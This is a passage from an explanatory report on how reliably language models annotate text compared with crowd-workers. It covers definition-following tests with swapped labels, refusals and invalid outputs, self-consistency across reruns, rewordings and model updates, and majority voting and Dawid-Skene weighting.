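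With swapped names, every version of the prompt scored between 0.064 and 0.191. In one example, North Korea threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The swapped codebook named the definition of a threat "aid", but the model still answered "threaten".

These low scores are hard to interpret because He and colleagues renamed the entries but not every mention of a label elsewhere in the prompt. Under the instructions, a protest making a request still counted as "protest", and the sample answers still used original names. The correct label for the hunger strike in the swapped codebook was "mobilize", so a model that answered "protest" was following one part of the prompt and breaking another. He and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of familiar names from that of conflicting guidance. The neutral-name test had a milder form of the same problem.

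### When definitions and names conflict

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, published in November, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the swapping test on three sets of political texts: BFRS, news reports of American protests from the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), and sentences from party manifestos. For each set, they made ten codebooks that moved every definition to a different label, and had Mistral-7B label 1,000 texts with each codebook. They sorted the answers by whether they matched the definition's new label, its original label, or neither.

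| | Labels in the codebook | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| BFRS | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Picking labels at random would match the moved definition 12.5% of the time on CCC, 8.3% on BFRS and 2.0% on the manifestos. Mistral did slightly worse than chance on CCC and barely better on the other two.

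The model does not seem to have ignored the definitions on BFRS, though. A model that ignored them would keep the original label about as often as it normally gets the label right. This is roughly what happened on CCC, where the model's ordinary F1 is about 0.64. On BFRS its ordinary F1 is about 0.55, but it kept only a fifth of the original labels. The moved definitions disrupted its labelling there without getting the model to follow them. Some of the disruption may come from the codebook itself, because the BFRS entries mention other categories by name, and those mentions stay the same when an entry is moved.

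In a smaller test with 200 texts and one rearrangement, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the moved definitions on 24.5% of the texts in both CCC and BFRS, and kept the original label about twice as often. It never followed the moved definition on the manifestos.

Researchers often fine-tune a model to improve its accuracy, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets, using between 4,710 and 20,978 texts that people had labelled. Ordinary F1 improved in all six cases. In a repeat of the swapping test, however, the fine-tuned models kept the original label more often in all six cases, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. Both models followed the moved definitions less often on CCC, by three to four points, and they showed no reliable change in three other cases.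 Only Llama on the manifestos followed them more often, by two points, and its rate of keeping the original label rose by more than twice as much.

This is to be expected because the training texts all carried labels from the original scheme, so a model could learn to reproduce those labels without relying more on the definitions. If a team fine-tunes a model on old protest data and then rewrites the definition to exclude strikes, the model's labels may still follow the old definition.

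Training can also make models follow definitions more closely. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) reports a similar test on labelling spoken requests. When the definitions were mismatched with the names, a pretrained model kept 17% of its original F1 score and a model with ordinary instruction tuning kept 21%. A model trained to follow definitions in the prompt kept 68%, falling from 0.766 to 0.522.

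Labelled examples in the prompt had a stronger effect than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave the models the training texts most similar to each new text, along with their labels, which raised Mistral's F1 on BFRS from 0.548 to 0.774. A program that took the most common label among the same examples, without a language model, achieved 93% of that gain. When every definition was moved to a new label but the examples kept their old ones, Mistral's score against the moved definitions was between 0.02 and 0.03. Relabelling the examples to match the definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. The question writers whom Parmar and colleagues studied also took their rule from the examples, but they never faced examples and definitions that contradicted each other.

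Most of the models in these tests have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024. Nobody seems to have published results of the swapping test for the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Smaller departures from the usual meaning

Real codebooks define familiar words to cover slightly more or less than usual, as ACLED does with strikes, rather than calling a threat "aid". Mishra and colleagues note that their test doesn't cover such definitions.

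Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models judge whether posts were toxic in five datasets, each with its own definition, and then gave the models definitions from other datasets. With definitions that required an attack on a group, the models labelled too few posts as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With a broad definition from online gaming, which covers any disruptive behaviour, they labelled too many, by 13 points. Both errors were in the direction that the wording called for. The models reported about the same confidence whichever definition they had, between 85% and 91% on average, so a researcher could not tell from their confidence that the definition was wrong.

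Correct definitions raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the prompts with definitions, examples or both, the models corrected only 34.8% of the errors they had made when given just the task's name. They corrected about one in five of the wrong answers in which they had reported more than 90% confidence.

Some of those may not have been real errors, because people disagree about what is toxic. One of the borrowed definitions also produced slightly higher accuracy (82.6%) than the datasets' own, which suggests that the official definitions don't fully describe how the original annotators labelled the posts. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) also tested swapped and altered definitions. It found that models often relied on what they had learned in training, particularly on general tasks, and that definitions made more difference on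 specialised ones.

### Finding out where the error lies

A model's label can differ from the reference label because the model misapplied a clear rule, because the rule was unclear, or because the reference label was wrong. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026), published in November, gives a procedure for telling these causes apart. Tai and Li find the categories with the worst or most lopsided scores, see which other categories the model confuses them with, and read five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made the error. If it supports the model's label, or if similar texts have different reference labels, the reference label is in doubt. If the rule is incomplete or contradicts itself, the codebook is defective. A fourth group covers disagreements that only a new decision about the concept could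 settle.

Tai and Li applied this to Llama-3.3-70B's labels on BFRS. The weakest category was "other", where the model found only 42% of the cases and labelled another 30% "assassination". Two codebook entries were at fault. The entry for "other" defined it mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and the entry for "assassination" had a note about bodies found with bullet wounds that didn't say someone must have singled out the victim. They rewrote both entries and tested them on 1,045 new texts. F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for "riot", whose entry they hadn't edited. Average F1 over all categories barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734.

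The model also did badly on government attacks on civilians, finding only 46% of them, because the reference labels were inconsistent. Some reports described security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants in almost the same words, but were labeled sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. Tai and Li did not rewrite that entry because this would only have taught the model to copy the inconsistency.

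Their other codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits by whether they claim credit, share it, shift blame or only describe. Llama put too many statements under "descriptive". One rule classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while another allowed them to count as giving credit. Removing the contradiction raised average F1 on new texts from 0.651 to 0.679. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, didn't make the same gains. Another revision, written to fix Gemma's errors, improved Gemma's results but worsened Llama's.

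Tai and Li also replaced the label names with codes such as "L001". This lowered the score for "other" but made little difference on the statements about summits, so models do not always depend heavily on label names.

The summit codebook also illustrates how much people depend on things outside the text. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and discussion. Tai and Li cite later work in which independent coders, using only the published codebook, reached about 0.43. A model that receives only the published text is in the same position as these later coders.

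The procedure does not measure how often each source of error occurs. Researchers examine only a handful of texts at a time, from the worst categories, and sort the errors according to their own reading of the rules.

### Answers that aren't labels

A model can also fail to follow instructions by returning something other than a valid label. In the sample that Halterman and Keith read by hand, this happened in 2% and 0% of responses for the two codebooks with 8 and 12 categories. With the manifestos, whose full codebook has 142 categories, 45% of Mistral-7B's responses broke the rules on labels, some by giving several labels and others by inventing new ones. When Mishra and colleagues tested models on 49 manifesto categories, Gemma-7B gave no valid label 43.5% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B always gave one.

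Structured output can prevent invalid labels without ensuring that the labels are correct. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral labelled examples but no list of the labels, 16.4% of its responses to the manifesto test set were unreadable. Restricting the output eliminated the unreadable responses, but the F1 score fell by 0.002. Most of the labels that replaced those responses were presumably wrong.

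Crowd-workers rarely give invalid labels because they usually choose from buttons, and they can click one even when they have no idea which is right. Restricting a model's output to valid labels likewise makes it produce one every time. The resulting dataset is complete, but it no longer contains the invalid labels that could have shown the researcher that something went wrong.

Format failures are uncommon in newer models. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested commercial models including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. The models answered questions rather than labelling, but each response had to include a line in a fixed format, and between 98.9% and 100% of them did.

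Refusals may be more serious because they are unlikely to be random. A model that refuses to label some hateful posts will probably refuse the worst ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful and the model refuses 20 of them. If the researcher drops the refusals, the measured rate is 80 out of 980, or 8.2% instead of 10%. If the program counts unreadable answers, including refusals, as "not hateful", the rate is 8.0%. Figures on how often current models refuse labelling tasks are hard to find, and researchers working with violent or hateful material should count refusals separately.

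How a study scores unreadable answers also affects its results. He and colleagues counted them as wrong in their main dataset. In a second dataset, where the choice was between cooperation and conflict, they counted them as "conflict", which will sometimes have been correct by chance.

### A worker's misreading and a model's

Each of the four causes of misreading in workers has a rough counterpart in a model.

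| In a worker | In a model | Where the model's errors fall | What may help the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the definition | The label's name outweighs the definition | Wherever the codebook departs from common usage | Examples that follow the definition, neutral names, training on following definitions |
| Misunderstands it | Applies part of an entry, or picks a label whose name appears in the text | Texts with a misleading word or an exception | A clearer entry, tested on new texts |
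| Prefers a personal standard | The concept learned in training differs from the codebook's | Too many or too few texts get the label | A model whose concept is closer to the codebook's |
| Meets an open case | Chooses a label without raising the problem | Similar cases may all go one way | A rule for the case |

Neutral label names help only to a limited extent. In one test, Mishra and colleagues swapped two definitions, left the old labels on the examples, and then replaced the label names with codes. Mistral's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.48 on CCC but only from 0.37 to 0.40 on BFRS. When a label's name and definition agree, neutral names usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

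Another result from Casanova and colleagues supports the comparison with a personal standard. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the answer was to each dataset's definition. Models whose answers were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets. This is only a correlation, but one would expect a similar pattern from people who start with different ideas of toxicity. However, a model has no opinion to defend, and its standard shifts when the definition changes, though not always far enough.

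Models may do the most unnoticed damage in cases the guidelines leave open. Halterman and Keith point out that expert annotators ask questions during a pilot, such as whether strikes count as protests, and the researcher then has to decide. A model that receives only the word "protest" will label strikes without asking. Crowd-workers often don't ask either, and most platforms make it awkward. But if several workers guess differently, their disagreement may lead the researcher to revisit the guidelines.

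In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith simulated a codebook that didn't specify whether violent events count as protests. In the simulated data, a peaceful protest raised an outcome by 1 and a violent event lowered it by 5. Expert labels couldn't correct the result, because the experts used the same incomplete codebook. With their settings, the measured effect of a protest would be about −0.5 instead of +1, even if the model made no mistakes.

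A model that relies on a label's name makes errors most like those of a worker who skips the definition, but the causes are less alike. The worker skips the definition to save time, and a bonus or the threat of rejection may make that worker go back and read it. The model already has the definition, and its labels usually depend on it to some extent. Rewriting the definition would not affect the labels of a worker who had never read it, whereas Mistral's labels on BFRS changed a great deal when the definitions changed, though mostly to wrong ones.

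A language model that can match a definition to its label may still annotate by the common meaning of the label's name. A quiz on the guidelines is therefore even weaker evidence that a model will apply them than that a worker will. Items for which the common meaning and the definition give different answers, such as a strike without a demonstration, test both models and workers.

The swapping test has no human baseline, because He and colleagues didn't give their altered codebooks to people and no one else seems to have done so. A careful worker could probably follow a codebook in which "aid" means a threat, though slowly and with some mistakes, and a hurried worker might do no better than Mistral. When Liu and colleagues corrected workers' mistakes on practice sentences, precision rose sharply, but the workers may have learned which kinds of sentence get which label without learning the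 rule. Fine-tuning raises the same doubt about models. Nobody tested whether the workers had learned the rule by changing the definitions afterwards.

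## Self-consistency when the same annotator is asked twice

Self-consistency, or intra-annotator agreement, is how often an annotator gives the same item the same label when asked again. A worker who has misread a rule will probably repeat the mistake, while one who slipped will probably get the item right the second time. Asking twice therefore provides some information about an annotator even without reference labels. Researchers use "self-consistency" for three different tests, and language models clearly do better than people on only one of them, despite their reputation for being more consistent.

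### Three ways of asking again

A researcher has at least three ways to retest an annotator on the tweet about the family of immigrants moving in next door. In an identical rerun, the researcher shows the tweet again with the same instructions. In a rewording test, the researcher asks the same question in other words or lists the labels in a different order. In a delayed retest, the researcher waits some weeks and then asks exactly as before.

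A crowd-worker who sees the same tweet twice within an hour may recognise it and repeat the earlier answer without thinking, so an identical rerun partly measures memory. Waiting longer reduces that problem, but in the meantime the worker may forget part of the guidelines or become stricter. A language model retains nothing between separate calls, so a rerun shows how much its label varies by chance. Waiting makes no difference unless somebody changes the model, and then the researcher is comparing two models.

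| | What a changed label can mean in a person | What it can mean in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | A slip, or an uncertain judgement (memory hides both) | An uncertain judgement, or small differences in the computation |
| Rewording test | The wording influenced the judgement (memory may hide this too) | The wording influenced the judgement |
| Delayed retest | Any of the above, forgotten guidelines or a new standard | Nothing new if the model is the same; otherwise, a difference between two models |

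Suppose an annotator would give a tweet label *k* with probability *p*ₖ, and memory plays no part. The probability of the same label on two occasions is then

$$\sum_k p_k^2$$

An annotator who would label a post "hate speech" 80% of the time gives it the same label twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An annotator who picks between two labels at random still repeats the label half the time.

### Sixteen workers after two weeks

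Researchers rarely ask annotators to label the same items twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-consistency. Most of these repeated the items within one session, and 15 didn't give enough information to work out the interval between labels. Two of the 56 papers varied the interval, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days, and both found that people became less consistent as it grew.

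In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues left two weeks between rounds. Thirty workers from Prolific began the first task, and the results come from the 16 who completed both rounds of all four tasks. Each task had 50 items. Workers judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, and whether one sentence followed from another. In the fourth task, anaphora, they judged whether an expression referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" doesn't).

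| Task | Labels | Two workers gave the same label | One worker gave the same label twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Average | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The researchers picked items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Workers would probably repeat themselves more often on ordinary material, so 74.2% is not a general rate of human self-consistency. Even for these items it may be slightly too high, because nearly half the people who started didn't finish, and the careless ones may have been more likely to leave.

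In the offensive-language task, workers agreed with their own earlier label 74.4% of the time, which is low even for difficult items. They would agree at this rate if they had a settled answer for about half of the texts and tossed a coin for the rest. Workers also departed from their own earlier label (25.8% of the time) almost as often as from another worker's (33.3%). Much of the apparent disagreement between workers would therefore appear even if one person did the whole job twice.

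### Agreement between workers and within them

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that the two rates together could show why people disagree about an item. Their table crosses the two rates, and each percentage is the share of items in that cell.

| | Workers agree with each other | Workers disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Workers repeat their own labels | Straightforward item (40%) | Subjective item, with different but settled views (14.5%) |
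| Workers change their own labels | Systematic errors, or a change in people's values (9%) | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work (36.5%) |

Asking the same annotators twice would plausibly help separate label variation from error. If eight people call a joke offensive, eight don't, and all sixteen give the same answer two weeks later, the two groups probably hold different views. If many switch in both directions, the joke or the guidelines are probably unclear. Unlike the VariErr procedure, this doesn't require asking annotators for their reasons.

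The cell in which workers agree with each other but not with themselves should be nearly empty. Suppose one worker gives label *k* with probability *p*ₖ and another with probability *q*ₖ, and neither changes between rounds. Then

$$\sum_k p_k q_k \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right)$$

because the right side exceeds the left by half the sum of the squared differences between *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ, which can't be negative. Two people can't be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. The 9% of items in this cell probably come from chance, since only 16 people took part, or from where the researchers drew the line between high and low agreement.

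To test the scheme, two postdoctoral researchers read the items on which workers had been inconsistent or had disagreed, and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the scheme worked, items marked subjective should have shown low agreement between workers and high self-consistency, but the marks had no significant relation to either rate.

This failure is only weak evidence against the scheme, because the two researchers hardly agreed about the marks. Before they settled their differences by discussion, their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. The experiment is stronger evidence that even trained readers can't tell from an item why other people will disagree about it. Abercrombie and colleagues also expected the offensive-language and sentiment tasks to be more subjective, but the gap between the two rates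 was largest for entailment, at 14 points.

### Running a model twice

Models rerun on identical inputs at temperature zero come close to perfect agreement with themselves, but don't always reach it. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran five models five times each on the same 100 items at a temperature near zero. The labels were identical 89.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, was 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa was only 0.39.

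Some newer models also change their labels between runs. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, had three models classify 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation, one per call. At temperature zero, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same labels every time. The kappa between runs was 0.89 to 0.92 for GLM-5.1 and about 0.77 to 0.80 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and both models were about as consistent at every temperature from 0 to 1.

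Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the scores the model computes can still change slightly between calls. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model's scores depend on a very large number of such sums.

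Rounding causes variation only when the hardware adds the numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order can depend on how many requests the provider's server is processing together. A researcher who sends the same tweet twice may therefore get slightly different scores because of other customers' requests.

The differences are usually in the last digits, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they can change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are almost equal. The label therefore probably changes mostly on borderline tweets. Models that write out their reasoning before the label are more likely to change it, because a long text contains many near-ties and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. This may be why DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which ran in its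 reasoning mode, was the least repeatable of the three.

The problem has a technical solution. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab has published routines whose results don't depend on the other requests in the batch, and that software for running models has begun to adopt them.

Identical labels can also hide variation in a model's probabilities. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business descriptions, A or B, was better. The model's probability for "A" ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and they report that a range this wide persists even at temperature zero. Because the probability never fell below one half, the label at temperature zero would have been "A" all 100 times.

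*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024) contains the best-known comparison with a person. One annotator with brief training and GPT-4o each sorted 339 news articles into 17 topics twice. The annotator's alpha across the two rounds was 0.80 and GPT-4o's was 0.93. Kuzman and Ljubešić don't state how long the annotator waited between rounds. If the wait was short, memory probably helped the annotator, and GPT-4o was still more consistent. Over several weeks, the annotator could have forgotten the guidelines, which would account for part of the difference.

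### The same question in other words

Subasic and colleagues also tested the effect of rewording prompts for models used as judges, which rate the quality of answers, conversations or summaries. For each rating task, they had a language model write four paraphrases of an established prompt and asked people to check that the meaning was the same. Kappa between the labels from the five versions averaged 0.40 across tasks and models in their main table, though they also give 0.24 in the text. Both figures are far below the 0.89 for identical prompts.

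| Rating task | Kappa across five wordings |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? (1 to 5) | 0.69 |
| Is the answer correct? (1 to 5) | 0.47 |
| Is the response understandable? (yes or no) | 0.31 |
| How good is the response overall? (1 to 10) | 0.28 |

Some of this instability may come from how it was measured. Kappa counts a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement. It also drops when one answer is much more common than the other, which could explain why answers to the original yes-or-no prompts matched the majority answer across the five versions in 94.7% of cases despite the low kappas.

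The paraphrases weren't always exact. One prompt asks "Is the response understandable?", and a paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy sentence can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful person might answer yes to the original and no to the paraphrase.

Unlike most studies of this kind, this one also tested people. Ten freelancers rated 650 items under the same set of wordings, with at least three people per item, and their kappa was 0.80. The study found that rewording affected people's ratings much less than models'.

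The human figure measures agreement among several annotators who worked under different wordings, so it isn't clearly a test of whether one person gives the same label twice. Subasic and colleagues also normalised the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1. If they did this by rescaling kappa's full range of −1 to 1, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. People would still score higher than the models, but by much less.

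Rewording a prompt can also change a model's accuracy. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that all asked which of six types of answer, such as a number or a place, a question calls for. Two models labelled 500 questions with each prompt at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%.

GPT-4o mini did best with a prompt that told it to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, and worst with one that asked what kind of answer the person asking would expect. The two prompts seem too similar in meaning to justify the gap of 26 percentage points.

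Both prompts named the six types without defining them. Röttger and colleagues found that people who receive only a short definition rely on their own judgement, and a model given only category names may likewise depend more on the rest of the prompt's wording. A full codebook might make the prompts more stable, but Liu didn't test one.

### The same options in another order

He and colleagues found that the order of the categories in a codebook affects models' labels. Camuffo and colleagues tested the simplest case, a choice between two options. They showed three models the same pair of business descriptions with A before B, and then with B before A. The order affected all three models' answers to some degree, GPT-4o mini's the least. Rewording the question in ways such as restructuring the clauses also moved the probability of choosing A, by up to 28 percentage points, while replacing words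 with synonyms moved it by only about three, which could be due to chance.

In another test, models scored one business plan from 0 to 100 on each of ten criteria. When the order of the criteria changed, scores on single criteria shifted by up to 12 points for GPT-4o mini and 11 for GPT-4o, but by at most 4.5 for GPT-5. Newer models may be less sensitive to order. Each of these tests uses a single pair of descriptions or a single plan, so they show that order can matter but not how often it changes a label in a real dataset.

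*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) ran a similar test on people. Annotators rated how similar two texts were, and later rated some of the pairs again with the texts in reverse order. The paper reports that individual annotators were highly stable, even though they agreed little with one another about overall similarity (alpha 0.37). In the table by Abercrombie and colleagues, that combination indicates a subjective task. However, similarity doesn't depend on order, so the question gives people little reason to favour the first or second text, and asking which text is better would be a harder test.

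### After weeks, or after an update

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports the most extreme human result, which comes from a single expert. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return", then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments began in similar places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were less stable (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had devised the scheme. Three models repeated the task almost immediately, and their labels had kappas of 0.50 to 0.85.

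Shvets treats the reader's and the models' self-consistency as different kinds of reliability and compares their levels only qualitatively. The reader had months to come to see the myths differently, but the models did not. The seven functions were named but not defined, so a changed label isn't necessarily an error.

An unchanged model would be as consistent with its earlier labels after ten months as after ten minutes. But researchers often use models that a provider runs and can replace. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software that uses language models, warns against relying on a general name such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer model at any time. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always refers to the same version. A researcher who uses the general name may get different labels in March and in June without having changed anything.

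*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 English-language school essays, and compared older and newer versions of the same or related models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. All five version changes made the scoring stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point Brazilian scale. A school that switched versions between two years could have seen its pupils' scores fall by 133 points even though their writing hadn't changed.

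These were new versions with new names, so a careful researcher would have noticed the switch. Sunkavalli also found that scoring the same 20 essays before and after a change was enough to detect four of the five shifts. But provider decisions can make a retest impossible. One of the 12 models became unavailable after it had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the English ones.

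Changes to a model are harder to study when its name stays the same. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked OpenAI models for 18 months on predictions of a physical property of materials. The size of their errors varied by 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5, and performance jumped within a single day after OpenAI changed the service in November 2024. The task wasn't annotation, and some of the variation may have been randomness between runs.

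### Perfectly consistent and always wrong

Suppose a form asks workers to enter 1 for hate speech and 0 for anything else, and one worker reverses the codes. The worker judges every tweet correctly but enters the wrong number. If the worker does the same with those tweets two weeks later, their self-consistency is 100% even though their accuracy is 0%.

The opposite can't happen, because inconsistency limits accuracy. If an annotator chooses between two labels and is right with probability *a* on every item, the rate of identical answers is *s* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)². For an annotator who is right more often than not, solving for *a* gives

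$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2s - 1}}{2}$$

and if some items are harder than others, average accuracy for the same *s* is lower still. With the 74.4% from the offensive-language task, *a* is about 85%. If those texts had correct labels, a worker with that rate could not have been right about more than 85% of them. High consistency, by contrast, guarantees nothing about accuracy.

More consistent models aren't always more accurate. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues had three models sort 5,072 Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey into 22 categories, twice at temperature zero. Mistral NeMo gave identical answers both times but was clearly less accurate than GPT-4o, which was slightly less consistent. Even GPT-4o's macro-F1 was only about 0.7 before fine-tuning. The Gemini model in Tichý and colleagues' study was also perfectly repeatable but less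 accurate than the others. Sunkavalli found that averaging several scores from the same model made them more stable but no closer to the human scores.

Liu describes a related pattern as "stubborn consistency". The same two models rated the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale, and their ratings matched the fact-checkers' about 30% of the time whatever the wording of the prompt. But any two wordings produced the same rating for only 46% to 71% of the statements.

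In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend self-consistency checks for people who record which of two model outputs they prefer, because there is no correct answer to score them against. These checks can catch workers who click at random, since they will repeat their choice only about half the time, but not workers who always choose the longer output without reading either.

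### Which tests favour models

A language model given the same prompt twice at temperature zero usually produces the same label. The kappas reported for reruns, about 0.8 to 1, are higher than most people would achieve after a gap long enough to forget their answers. This advantage depends partly on the temperature, and the models that Subasic and colleagues tested were very inconsistent at 0.7.

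People seem to be more self-consistent than language models when the wording changes, but the evidence is mainly one study with ten freelancers and an unclear scale. Most of the models tested were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and GPT-5's smaller order effects suggest that the gap may have narrowed.

Almost no one has retested both crowd-workers and language models after a delay. Abercrombie and colleagues tested only people, Sunkavalli tested only models, and Shvets retested a person after months but models almost immediately. If a researcher keeps a downloaded model, a delayed retest should give the same result as an identical rerun, and the model would probably be more consistent than most people. If the researcher instead calls a provider's model by a general name, the result depends on what the provider has changed in the meantime. No study seems to have given the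 same items to such a model and to a group of crowd-workers on the same two dates.

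## Independent errors, shared errors and what majority voting can repair

A majority vote among several workers can be much more accurate than any one of them, so a model that outperforms the typical worker may still be less accurate than a majority vote of five. The outcome depends on how often the workers make the same mistakes.

### Five workers and one model

Suppose five workers label tweets as hate speech or not, and each is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a tweet that one worker gets wrong is no more likely than any other to mislead the next. The majority is right whenever at least three workers are, and the probability of that is

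$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.75^{j}\,0.25^{5-j} = 0.896$$

If three workers each label an item correctly with probability 0.75 and err independently, their majority vote is correct with probability 0.844. This probability approaches 1 as more such workers vote. Condorcet proved this in his jury theorem of 1785, which requires voters who err independently and are right more than half the time.

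A language model that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than each of these workers but nearly ten points less accurate than the majority vote of all five. Taking the majority label from five runs of the model would raise its accuracy to 94.2% if each run had an independent 80% chance of being right on every tweet. But models give mostly the same labels on every run at temperature zero, and a model that always gives the same labels stays at 80% however many times it runs. Rewording the prompt changes more labels, and Liu found that a majority vote across reworded prompts raised accuracy. Even that vote can't correct the tweets that a model mislabels under most wordings.

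### When the workers share a misreading

Now suppose that one tweet in five mocks prejudice, and that all five workers mislabel every such tweet because they have missed the exception for mockery. On the other tweets they are right 93.75% of the time and err independently, so each worker's overall accuracy is still 75%. The majority vote is right on nearly all the other tweets but on none of the mocking ones, so its accuracy is 79.8%. This removes the crowd's advantage over the model, and hiring more workers won't restore it.

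The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote when each worker is right 75% of the time overall.

| Tweets that every worker misreads | Three workers | Five workers | A very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 86.8% | 90% |
| 20% | 79.1% | 79.8% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Every worker in the table has the same accuracy, so a researcher can't tell which row applies by testing workers one at a time. The researcher has to check whether the workers get the same tweets wrong.

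Voting can also make things worse. If hurried workers are each right about only 40% of the jokes and err independently, a majority of five will be right about 32%. This probably happened before Liu, Soderland and colleagues improved the training and screening, when a majority of five workers marked many relations that were only likely.

### Weighting workers by reliability

Dawid and Skene's method, published in 1979, weights each annotator's labels by their estimated reliability instead of counting all votes equally. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, which uses it to combine the labels of two language models, sets out the calculation. That 2026 study gives the probability that an item belongs to class *k* as proportional to

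$$\pi_k \prod_a C^{(a)}_{k,\,\ell_a}$$

where π*ₖ* is how common the class is, and *C* is a table for annotator *a* of how often they give each label to items of each true class. The product runs over the labels ℓ that the annotators gave to this item.

Suppose half of all tweets are hate speech. Worker A is right 90% of the time, and workers B and C are each right 60% of the time. A labels a tweet "not hate speech" and the other two label it "hate speech". The score for "hate speech" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, and the score for "not hate speech" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. A's label is therefore 80% likely to be correct, although a majority vote would choose "hate speech".

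Nobody knows the true classes at the start, so the method alternates between two steps. It begins with a guess, usually the majority label, and estimates each annotator's table as if the guess were true. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each class for every item, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The GitHub study started from 400 human labels instead of a guess, which makes sense because two annotators can't form a majority when they disagree.

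This method can repair some systematic errors as well as random ones. If one worker reverses the codes for the two labels, the method will learn to swap that worker's labels back, but only because the other workers use the codes correctly.

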